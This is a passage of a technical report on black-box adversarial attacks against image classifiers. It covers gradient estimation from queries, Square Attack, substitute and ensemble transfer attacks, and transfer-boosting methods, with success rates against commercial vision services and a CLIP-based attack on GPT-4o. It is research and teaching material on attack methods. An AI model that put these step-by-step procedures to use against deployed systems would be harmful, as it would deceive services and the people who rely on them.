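# Gradient and feature priors in black-box adversarial attacks: how knowledge from surrogate models is reused

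## Adversarial examples and the cost of attacking an unseen model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers have studied the problem mostly on image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return a label such as "bagel". The weakness has been known publicly since about 2013, and most state-of-the-art classifiers still have it, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

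In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute directly how to change an image to fool it. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the network under attack, called the target model, but can send it images and read its outputs. Each image sent counts as one query. The attacker can also use a surrogate model, a second network that does the same task and that the attacker can inspect fully. Networks that learn the same task tend to share weaknesses, so an image that fools the surrogate will often fool the target.

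A prior is anything the attacker knows before the first query about which changes to the image are likely to work. A gradient prior is the surrogate's loss gradient at the current image, used as a guess at the target's gradient. A feature prior comes from the surrogate's internal layers instead of its final output. How much either prior helps depends on how many queries the attack would need without it.

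### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write the image x as a list of D numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and let y be its correct label. The loss L(x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier gives less weight to y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. An untargeted attack aims at any wrong label, and Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, write it as a constrained maximisation:

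maximise L(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label t and minimises L(x′, t) under the same constraint. The attack succeeds only if the classifier returns t. With a thousand possible labels, a targeted attack is much harder than an untargeted one.

ε is the perturbation budget, and p determines how it is measured. The l∞ norm measures the largest change to any number in the image, so a budget of 0.05 lets every colour value move by up to 5% of its range. The l2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them. Attacks that read the target's scores often replace the cross-entropy with a margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. The margin falls below zero exactly when the classifier changes its answer. *BlackboxBench*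 (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) bases its general formulation of such attacks on this margin.

The standard way to solve the problem with full access to the model is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as the reference white-box attack. The untargeted version works as follows.

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
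2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image. It lists how fast the loss rises as each of the D numbers rises.
3. Turn g into a step direction s. Under l2, divide g by its length. Under l∞, keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Move the image a distance set by the step size η, to x + ηs.
5. Project back into the budget. Under l∞ this means clipping each number to within ε of its original value; under l2 it means shrinking the total change to length ε if it has grown longer. Clip to the valid pixel range as well.
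6. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the iterations run out.

Step 3 uses signs because, for a small change δ, the loss near x is roughly L(x) + g·δ. If each entry of δ can be at most ε in size, this sum is largest when every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of g. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of this kind with η = ε.

Climbing a network's loss in this way is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images of handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values. This suggests, but does not prove, that an attacker with gradients needs little else. Only step 2 requires access to the model's internals, and the black-box methods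 built on PGD replace that step and keep the rest.

### What the attacker can see

Services differ in how much information they return. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with commercial systems of the time. Some returned a probability for every label. Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for a varying number of top labels, and the scores did not sum to one. Google Photos returned labels without scores. In the most restrictive case, which *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calls "no-box", the attacker may not query the target at all before submitting the finished image and has only a surrogate to guide the attack.

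An attack on a target that returns scores is score-based, and one on a target that returns only its top label is label-only (the literature also says hard-label or decision-based). The difference in cost is large. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3, a classifier for the thousand-label ImageNet photograph collection, with an l∞ budget of 0.05:

| What each query returned | Success rate | Median queries |
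|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The attack in each row was suited to that level of access, and the last row covers 100 images while the others cover 1,000, so the ratios are rough. Methods have improved a great deal since, but the gap remains. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. This matters because, as *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) points out, deployed applications typically return only the label.

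Queries also cost money and take time. In 2018, one commercial image filter charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance, which put a million-query attack at about $2,400. A defender can also look for long runs of nearly identical images.

### Estimating a gradient from answers

Suppose the target returns all its scores. The attacker can then compute the loss at any image for the price of one query, and the most direct route to a gradient is to nudge one coordinate at a time. Chen and colleagues did this in ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, the name for optimising a function from its values alone. For coordinate i they used the symmetric difference

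ĝᵢ = (L(x + heᵢ) − L(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is the image that is 1 at coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, and h is a small constant (0.0001 in their experiments). Each coordinate takes two queries, so a full gradient takes 2D. A one-sided difference that reuses L(x) takes D + 1 and is somewhat less accurate.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has D = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Estimating one gradient takes 150,529 queries with the one-sided method and 301,056 with the symmetric one. PGD uses a new gradient at every step, so ten steps take about 1.5 million or 3 million queries per image. At the 2018 price above, ten steps with the one-sided method would cost about $3,600.

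Estimating the full gradient is impractical for full-size images, so Chen and colleagues designed ZOO to pick 128 coordinates at random at a time and update each as soon as its slope is estimated. For untargeted ImageNet tests, they also searched for a perturbation on a 32 by 32 pixel grid and enlarged it to the size of the image. This succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images against Inception-v3, with perturbations about three times as long as a white-box attack needed. An attack that ran to its limit still made 192,000 slope estimates, which took 384,000 queries. A targeted attack that made the model classify a bagel as a grand piano first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries at 256 per iteration.

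The random gradient-free method (RGF) drops the coordinates and probes along random directions that change every pixel at once. In the notation of Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, with the loss written as L, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ ((L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x)) / σ) · uᵢ

where u₁ to u_q are random directions and σ is a small step. Each fraction measures the slope of the loss along one direction. Multiplying by uᵢ turns that slope back into an image-sized vector, long if the direction mattered and short if it did not, and the average over all q vectors leans toward the true gradient. The loss at x serves every term, so the estimate costs q + 1 queries, and the attacker chooses q.

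Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues brought to black-box attacks, is a close variant. It draws directions from a Gaussian distribution and tests each one both forwards and backwards, computing [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] / (2σ) with two queries per direction. For Gaussian directions, the one-sided and two-sided forms have the same expected value, an identity given in *Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization* (2024). That value is the exact gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average of L over small Gaussian perturbations of x.

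So the estimate is right on average, but its variance is high. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these estimators, shows that the mean squared length of a one-direction estimate is on the order of D times the squared length of the true gradient. A random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so nearly all of each probe's contribution is noise.

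The estimate's accuracy follows exactly from a theorem by Cheng and colleagues. When q directions are drawn uniformly at unit length and the estimate is optimally rescaled, it captures a share q/(D + q − 1) of the gradient's squared length. The square root of that share serves as the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. At D = 150,528, fifty directions give 0.018. Reaching 0.1 takes about 1,520 directions, and reaching 0.5 takes about 50,000.

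Attacks can succeed even when the estimated gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.018 with the true one. Cheng and colleagues ran RGF with fifty directions per step as an untargeted l2 attack on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. It fooled the model on 99.6% of images with an average of 673 queries for the whole attack, compared with 969 for NES. That is less than half a percent of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient coordinate by coordinate. The attack works partly because errors made at different steps point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, while the small correct component adds up. PGD also tolerates inaccurate gradients. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step l∞ attack the correct sign for a random 20% of coordinates and random signs for the rest, and it still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

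A different estimator apparently could not do much better with the same query results. Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES comes very close to the least-squares estimate when queries are far fewer than the number of dimensions, D, and that least squares is optimal in a natural sense if the gradient is an arbitrary unknown vector. Gasnikov and colleagues report a consistent lower bound: for smooth convex functions and Euclidean distance, over a wide range of accuracies, any method that uses only function values needs more queries than methods that use gradients, by a factor of D. A classifier's loss is not convex, so the bound does not apply directly to attacks.

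Gradients of image classifiers have structure, which weakens the optimality result because it assumes they are arbitrary vectors. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values, and gradients at successive steps of an attack are also similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. When they built both regularities into their estimator, the failure rate of an untargeted l∞ attack on Inception-v3 fell from 22.2% to 4.6%, and average queries on successful attacks fell from 1,735 to 1,117.

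### Square Attack, the baseline without gradients

An attacker can also do without the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search. It proposes a change, queries the target, and keeps the change only if the margin shrank. The main design choice is which changes to propose. The l∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel up or down by the full ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and resets each colour channel inside it to plus or minus ε. The squares start at about 50 pixels on a side for a 224-pixel image and shrink on a fixed schedule. Every proposal uses nearly the whole perturbation budget and takes one query.

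With an l∞ budget of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries, the untargeted attack failed on none of the ResNet-50 images and needed 73 queries on average, with a median of 11. The bandit method from *Prior Convictions*, with both its regularities built in, averaged 727 in the same test. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the classifier at least half the time. (The RGF figures above come from an l2 attack with its own budget and do not compare directly with these.)

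Square Attack uses no surrogate, but it relies on prior knowledge about convolutional networks. These networks read an image through small square filters, and a square block of changes completely fills more of those filters than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead scattered the same number of changed pixels at random and drew each sign independently, the average on ResNet-50 rose from 73 queries to 401. Because Square Attack needs so few queries, a surrogate could save only a few dozen in an untargeted attack on an undefended classifier with a perturbation budget of 0.05. It could save far more in targeted attacks or against models that return only labels.

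### What a surrogate gradient could add

An attacker can compute a surrogate's gradient by backpropagation at every step of PGD without querying the target. The gradient's usefulness depends on the alignment α, the cosine between it and the target's gradient at the same image. By the formula above, a surrogate gradient with α = 0.1 on a 224×224 image is as useful for one step as an RGF estimate from about 1,520 queries.

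The surrogate and the target are different functions, so their gradients can differ. As Cheng and colleagues observe, an attack that relies on the surrogate's gradient alone cannot adjust when that gradient leads to an image the target still classifies correctly. PGD keeps raising the surrogate's loss whether or not the target's loss changes, and more computation on the same surrogate does not reveal the error. More queries to the target always improve a query-based gradient estimate, but very slowly at D = 150,528. Cheng and colleagues' method, P-RGF, combines the two approaches by biasing the random query directions toward the surrogate's gradient. Once the attacker has the target's loss at the current image, one more query a small step along the surrogate's gradient measures whether the target's loss rises in that direction, and how steeply.

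## The first transfer attacks: trained substitutes and ensembles of public models

Before methods such as P-RGF combined surrogates with queries, attackers built the whole adversarial image on a surrogate and relied on that image to fool the target too. Two papers from 2016, both formally published in 2017, introduced the main ways of getting a good enough surrogate. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a surrogate on the target's outputs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, downloaded several public networks and looked for a single image that fooled them all.

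### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the target's top label and has no large training set. Such an attacker can still send images to the target, record the labels and train a surrogate on them. A surrogate trained this way is called a substitute. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, credits this work as the first to use a stolen model to create adversarial examples.

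The hard part is choosing which images to send. Papernot and colleagues first tried random Gaussian noise, and the substitutes failed to learn. They thought this was probably because noise does not resemble the inputs the target normally receives. A noise image doesn't look like any particular digit, so the attacker learns little from its label about where the target separates a 3 from an 8.

Their solution, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, derives new images from a few realistic ones. The Jacobian of the substitute F is a table with one row per label and one column per pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that label's probability changes as that pixel gets brighter. The procedure has six steps.

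1. Collect a small seed set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Query the target for the label of every image in the set that does not have one yet.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on the labelled set.
5. For each image x with target label y, take the Jacobian row for y, keep only the signs, and add the new image x + λ·sign(J_F(x)[y]) to the set.
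6. Return to step 3, for a fixed number of rounds.

Papernot and colleagues used λ = 0.1, which moves each pixel by a tenth of its range. Step 5 resembles an FGSM step, but it follows the slope of the assigned label's probability instead of the slope of the loss. The new images therefore lie where the substitute's output changes quickly, and the target's labels for them show whether those changes are correct. The attacker aims to copy the target's decision boundaries, the surfaces where its label changes, with as few queries as possible, and doesn't need the substitute to be highly accurate. After training, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and submits the result to the target.

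The set doubles in every round, so n seed images cost n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds.

### Results on hosted models

The first hosted target was a classifier trained by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. The resulting classifier, which they could not inspect, was 94.97% accurate. They then trained a substitute from 150 other MNIST images over six rounds and used it to craft 10,000 adversarial images with FGSM, at an l∞ budget of 0.3. Although the substitute recognised only 81.20% of test digits, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial images.

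Papernot and colleagues also used a second seed set of 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. It gave a substitute with 67.00% accuracy and a misclassification rate of 78.72%, so the attack did not depend on images from the target's own collection. They report 6,400 training images, which fits six doublings of the hand-drawn set. Six doublings of 150 images take 9,600 queries.

An inaccurate substitute can therefore work well. In a test on 43 kinds of traffic sign, images from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as those from substitutes with 71.42%, or better. Papernot and colleagues' figures suggest that the substitute's architecture matters somewhat, although they concluded that its effect is limited. With a perturbation budget of 0.4, a digit classifier that they had trained themselves misclassified 61% to 76% of the images made using substitutes with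 convolutional layers, compared with 43% to 54% for substitutes without them.

Doubling the set soon becomes expensive. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a companion paper, limited the growth with reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The first σ rounds run as before. After that, each round augments only κ randomly chosen images, and the total number of queries becomes

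n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

With n = 100, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. A second refinement reverses the sign of λ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range. When the target was a neural network, the original method's substitute agreed with it on 78.01% of test digits. Alternating the sign raised agreement to 89.28%, and adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%.

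Papernot and colleagues tested both versions on digit classifiers trained and hosted by Amazon and Google, starting from 100 seed images. The substitute was either a neural network or logistic regression, a much simpler model with a single layer of weights. The table gives the share of adversarial images that each service misclassified, again with a budget of 0.3.

| Training queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
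|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

These were easy targets. Both services misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. Amazon's model was itself a logistic regression, according to its documentation, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* found this type especially vulnerable. In its experiments, adversarial images transferred between logistic regression models more than 94% of the time, but images built on other types of model fooled a deep network at most 38.27% of the time. A budget of 0.3 is also six times the 0.05 used in most of the ImageNet experiments described above, although digits remain readable at 0.3.

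Later uses of the method on other targets had mixed results. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) started from 2,000 digits and used 64,000 queries to train a substitute with about 96% accuracy. Chen and colleagues compared the method with ZOO, starting from 150 images and giving the substitute the same architecture as the target. On MNIST, FGSM images from this substitute succeeded in 40.6% of untargeted and 7.48% of targeted attacks, while ZOO succeeded in 100% and 98.9%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the substitute's success rates were 76.1% for untargeted and 11.48% for targeted attacks.

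Chen and colleagues did not run the substitute attack on ImageNet because they judged that a substitute for Inception-v3 would need a very large network and a huge amount of augmented data. With ten seed images for each of 1,000 labels, the attack would require 640,000 queries after six rounds. Even on CIFAR-10, *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forests* (2019) found substitutes very hard to train. More recent work has looked for better training images, and *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) trains its substitutes on synthetic ones.

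### Attacking several public networks at once

For a common task such as photograph classification, an attacker can use networks that other people have already trained instead of training one. Liu and colleagues studied five networks trained on ImageNet: GoogLeNet, VGG-16, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, and for each one chose a target label far in meaning from the true label. They measured the size of a perturbation by its root mean square deviation (RMSD), which is roughly the typical change to a colour value on a scale from 0 to 255.

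Untargeted adversarial images from a single surrogate transferred well when the perturbation was large. At an RMSD of about 23, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly, whereas random noise of the same size left every network at least 66% accurate. Below an RMSD of 2, the images still fooled the surrogate, but the other networks classified 84% to 100% of them correctly. For comparison, an l∞ budget of 0.05 limits the change to each pixel value to about 13 on this scale.

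Targeted images made with a single surrogate almost never transferred with their labels. The surrogate gave nearly all of them the chosen label, but the other networks did so for at most 5%, even at an RMSD of about 31. A targeted image must fall in the region of one particular label, and networks differ more in the labels they give as an image moves further from the original. Optimising against only one network does not favour points that also lie in the right region for the others.

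Liu and colleagues therefore optimised one image against several networks together. For a target label t, their objective is

minimise −log(Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(t | x′)) + c·d(x′, x) over x′

where pᵢ(t | x′) is the probability that network i gives to label t, the weights wᵢ add up to 1, d measures the distance from the original image, and c sets how much that distance counts. In the experiments all weights were equal and c was zero, so the optimiser's step size controlled the amount of distortion. Each attack ran for 100 iterations.

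To test transfer, they built images on four networks and submitted them to the fifth. The table compares these results with those from the best of the four networks used alone, at about the same RMSD.

| Held-out target | Chosen label returned, best single surrogate | Chosen label returned, ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% |
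| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

Since the distortion was similar, the gain must come from the ensemble. It was largest for the ResNets, each of which had two closely related networks among the surrogates, and smallest for GoogLeNet, which had none. An attacker who knows nothing about the target's architecture should probably expect results nearer those in the lower rows. The objective also allows a high probability in one network to offset a low one in another, and between 1% and 37% of the images failed on a given member of their own ensemble. In untargeted ensemble attacks, the held-out network classified at most 6% of the images correctly, with an RMSD of only about 17.

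All five networks had been trained on the same photographs, which probably made transfer easier. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) removed this advantage by training surrogates on separately collected images, and found that fixed perturbations made with these surrogates did not work well against ImageNet classifiers.

### Clarifai and later commercial targets

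Liu and colleagues then attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose training data and architecture they did not know. Clarifai returned several descriptive labels per image from its own vocabulary, which differed greatly from ImageNet's. They submitted 100 targeted adversarial images built on VGG-16 alone and 100 built on an ensemble of every network except ResNet-152. The service returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the VGG-16 images and 76% of the ensemble images. It returned labels close to the chosen target for 2% and 18%, respectively.

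In one case, the target label for a picture of a pug was "sea lion", and Clarifai's labels for the altered image included "sea seal" and "ocean". Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether labels were close, so the 18% is approximate. The images were also considerably distorted, with an RMSD of about 31. Still, the experiment showed that targeted transfer to an unknown commercial system was possible without using its answers to build the images.

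Later tests on commercial services gave very uneven results. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) made 36,000 adversarial images using 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method, and sent them to four cloud services. Averaged over the combinations with ResNet surrogates, misclassification rates were 23% for Google, 19% for Baidu, 7% for Amazon and 6% for Alibaba. The services returned the same wrong label as the surrogate for 3% to 10% of images. Mao and colleagues cited this as evidence against the claim that targeted images made with a single surrogate almost never transfer. However, their surrogates had only ten labels, so a match was probably easier than with a thousand.

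Better attack algorithms provide stronger evidence against the claim. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) got the chosen label, or one close in meaning, into Google Cloud Vision's ten returned labels for 342 of 500 images, compared with 232 for the method it improved on. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) used an ensemble against the same service and reached an average success rate of up to 70% over five target labels. A single surrogate is therefore less limiting than it appeared in 2016, when the optimisation method was at least part of the problem.

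### Nearly perpendicular gradients and similar boundaries

Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are almost orthogonal, even though similar gradients would be the simplest explanation for transfer. The average cosine between gradients at the same image was 0.03 or 0.04 for two ResNets and 0.01 for GoogLeNet and any ResNet. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) later reported comparable averages between surrogates and unseen targets, 0.024 with an established attack and 0.032 with its own.

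These cosines are small but not negligible. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude. A surrogate gradient with α = 0.02 is about as accurate as the fifty-direction RGF estimates described above, so later attacks could use it to guide queries.

Papernot and colleagues had reported that the gradients of substitute and target are correlated, which seems to conflict with this. They compared the signs of the two gradients over the MNIST test images, and a statistical test rejected independence for every substitute they tried. The signs agreed most often at the centre of the image, where the digit is, and agreement increased as the substitute trained. But such a test can easily reject independence even when the correlation is weak, and MNIST digits are far simpler than ImageNet photographs.

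Weak alignment also helps explain why an ensemble works. Suppose that k surrogate gradients have equal length, are perpendicular to one another, and each have cosine α with the target's gradient. Their average has cosine √k·α with the target's gradient, because averaging keeps the shared part and partly cancels the parts specific to each network. With four surrogates and α = 0.02, the cosine rises to 0.04. This is still not enough for a single-step targeted attack. When Liu and colleagues moved once along the ensemble's gradient, the held-out network returned the chosen label for at most 1% of images. Their successful attacks recomputed the gradients at each of 100 iterations.

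A gradient describes a network's behaviour only very close to the image, while an attack moves some distance away. To look further out, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it. They plotted the label that each of five networks, including VGG-16, gave at every point on the resulting plane. The regions where the networks classified the image correctly had closely matching outlines. All five regions were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, so following this gradient soon led to errors in the other four networks too.

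VGG-16's region also had a small hole that the others lacked. A slight perturbation that lands in such a hole fools VGG-16 but not the other networks, which may be why small perturbations transfer poorly. In a second plot, one direction was a targeted perturbation built on four of the networks. These four networks' regions for the target label overlapped well, and the held-out ResNet-101 had a smaller region with nearly the same centre.

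Both plots show a single photograph, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. Liu and colleagues found a broader sign of shared boundaries in their full set of 100 images. When two networks both misclassified an untargeted adversarial image built on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, depending on the pair, even though there were 999 possible wrong labels.

Nearly orthogonal gradients become a problem as the ensemble grows. In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), a different team despite the shared surnames, used up to 64 surrogates and found that with plain averaging, conflicting gradients cancelled until the optimisation stalled. With optimisers that reduce this conflict, the targeted success rate rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of surrogates, so each doubling of the ensemble added about the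 same number of percentage points.

The same team then made adversarial images using 12 public CLIP encoders, networks trained to match pictures with text, and asked commercial multimodal models to describe the images. With an l∞ budget of 16/255, or about 0.06, descriptions from OpenAI's GPT-4o mentioned the target object for 52% of images when it was a car and 99% when it was a cat, with other objects in between.

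### Where the queries go

The two 2016 attacks require different things from the attacker. Papernot and colleagues made 6,400 queries to train their substitute before attacking any image, but the finished substitute can be used on any number of images. Over the 10,000 test digits, that averages 0.64 queries per image, but an attacker who wants to alter only one image still needs all 6,400. Liu and colleagues made no queries to build their images, but they needed public networks that do nearly the same task as the target. For a private task with unusual labels, such networks may not exist, and a trained substitute may be the only choice.

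*Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the term "transfer-based" only for attacks that send the target no queries while the attacker prepares them, which excludes trained substitutes. This report uses the term more broadly, for both trained substitutes and ensembles of public models, because neither uses the target's answers to correct the final image. In the Clarifai test, 82 of the 100 ensemble images did not receive a label close to the chosen one, and the method had no way to use those answers to improve the images. Later attacks do use the target's answers, for example by changing the ensemble's weights after each failed query. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) fooled Google Cloud Vision this way on 91% of images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image.

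## Making gradients and features carry over between models

A perturbation can fool its surrogate every time and still fail on most other networks. *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2018) describes this as overfitting, because the image exploits the architecture and internal features of one network. In training, a model overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. In a transfer attack, the surrogate corresponds to the training examples and the unseen target to the new ones.

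A February 2026 benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), shows how large the effect is. It compares dozens of transfer attacks under the same conditions, mostly with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 1,000 images and an l∞ budget of 16/255. A single FGSM step fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images and VGG-16 on 54.6%. I-FGSM, which is PGD started from the original image, took ten smaller steps and fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The extra steps raised the surrogate's loss much further but made the images less effective against other models.

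Most methods for improving transfer average gradients, as an ensemble does. An attacker with only one surrogate can still vary the step, the way it presents the image to the surrogate, or the point at which the surrogate computes the gradient.

### Momentum, transformed copies and neighbouring points

Momentum averages over steps. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) introduced it to transfer attacks as MI-FGSM. Write xₙ for the altered image at step n, ∇L(xₙ) for the surrogate's loss gradient there, and Π for the projection back into the budget. The update is

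gₙ₊₁ = μ·gₙ + ∇L(xₙ) / ‖∇L(xₙ)‖₁

xₙ₊₁ = Π[xₙ + η·sign(gₙ₊₁)]

The running total g starts at zero, and the decay factor μ sets how much of it is kept at each step. Dividing each gradient by its l1 norm, the sum of its absolute entries, gives every step the same weight. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that g therefore accumulates directions instead of raw values, which prevents strong oscillation.

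With the common setting μ = 1, g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are +3, −2 and +2. I-FGSM raises the pixel's value, lowers it, then raises it again. MI-FGSM raises it at every step, because the running totals are +3, +1 and +3.

Input diversity (DI), from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), varies the presentation of the image. At each step, with probability p, the attack shrinks the image to a random size and pads it back to full size at a random position. It then replaces ∇L(xₙ) in the update with

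∇L(T(xₙ))

where T is the random transformation and the gradient is still taken with respect to xₙ. At p = 0 this is the original attack, and at p = 1 the surrogate only ever receives transformed images. DI averages out the parts of the gradient that depend on the exact scale and position of the object. It computes one gradient per step, so the averaging happens across steps, with the help of momentum.

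The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA) varies the image much more. It cuts the image into random blocks, applies a different transformation to each, and averages the gradients of several such copies at every step:

(1/K)·Σₖ ∇L(Tₖ(xₙ))

The blocks keep their arrangement, so the object stays recognisable while its local details change. This reduces the surrogate's dependence on particular details more than shrinking the whole picture does.

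Variance tuning averages over nearby images. It defines the gradient variance at x as the mean gradient in a small neighbourhood minus the gradient at x itself:

V(x) = E[∇L(x′)] − ∇L(x), for random x′ near x

The momentum update then uses ∇L(xₙ) + V in place of ∇L(xₙ). In Wang and colleagues' version, V is measured at xₙ, so the ∇L(xₙ) terms cancel and leave the neighbourhood's mean gradient. The original method takes V from the previous step, which gives nearly the same average if the image has moved little. Either way, the update loses variations in the surrogate's loss that are narrower than the neighbourhood. Implementations commonly sample 20 neighbours per step, which requires more computation but no queries to the target model.

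The table gives results from Wang and colleagues' benchmark. ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and differs greatly from the convolutional ResNet-50. The last column averages over 13 models: the surrogate, seven other undefended networks and five defences.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 27.7% |
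| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% |
| DI with momentum | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% | 49.6% |
| Variance tuning with momentum | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 52.7% |
| SIA with momentum | 99.4% | 94.3% | 50.0% | 71.1% |

All five attacks fool the surrogate almost every time, so success on the surrogate does not predict which of them will transfer. OPS, a newer method that combines random transformations with random perturbations, transfers better than these five, averaging 91.2% and fooling the ViT on 90.6% of images. Other newer methods did worse than older ones. AI-FGTM, a later variant of MI-FGSM, averaged 36.3%. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in earlier papers, some of which left out strong baselines.

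*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that resizing, a common input transformation, can reduce transfer when the surrogate is robust (trained to resist adversarial examples). Most earlier work had treated input transformations as helpful regardless of how the surrogate was trained.

### Flat regions of the loss

Averaging over neighbours favours images surrounded by a small region of high loss, and these should transfer better. If the target's loss surface resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, an image on a broad plateau will still have a high loss, but one on a narrow peak may not.

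Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, compare two ways to measure flatness within a distance ξ of the altered image x′:

Ψ₀(x′) = max [L(x′) − L(x″)] over x″ near x′

Ψ₁(x′) = ξ · max ‖∇L(x″)‖₂ over x″ near x′

Ψ₀ is the largest drop in loss nearby, and Ψ₁ depends on the steepest slope nearby. An earlier attack, reverse adversarial perturbation, looks for a small Ψ₀, and another, PGN, looks for a small Ψ₁. Zhang and colleagues argue that either can settle in a spot that looks flat locally but has sharp changes close by, which they call deceptive flatness. Their objective combines the two measures:

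maximise L(x′) − λ[β·Ψ₀(x′) + (1 − β)·Ψ₁(x′)]

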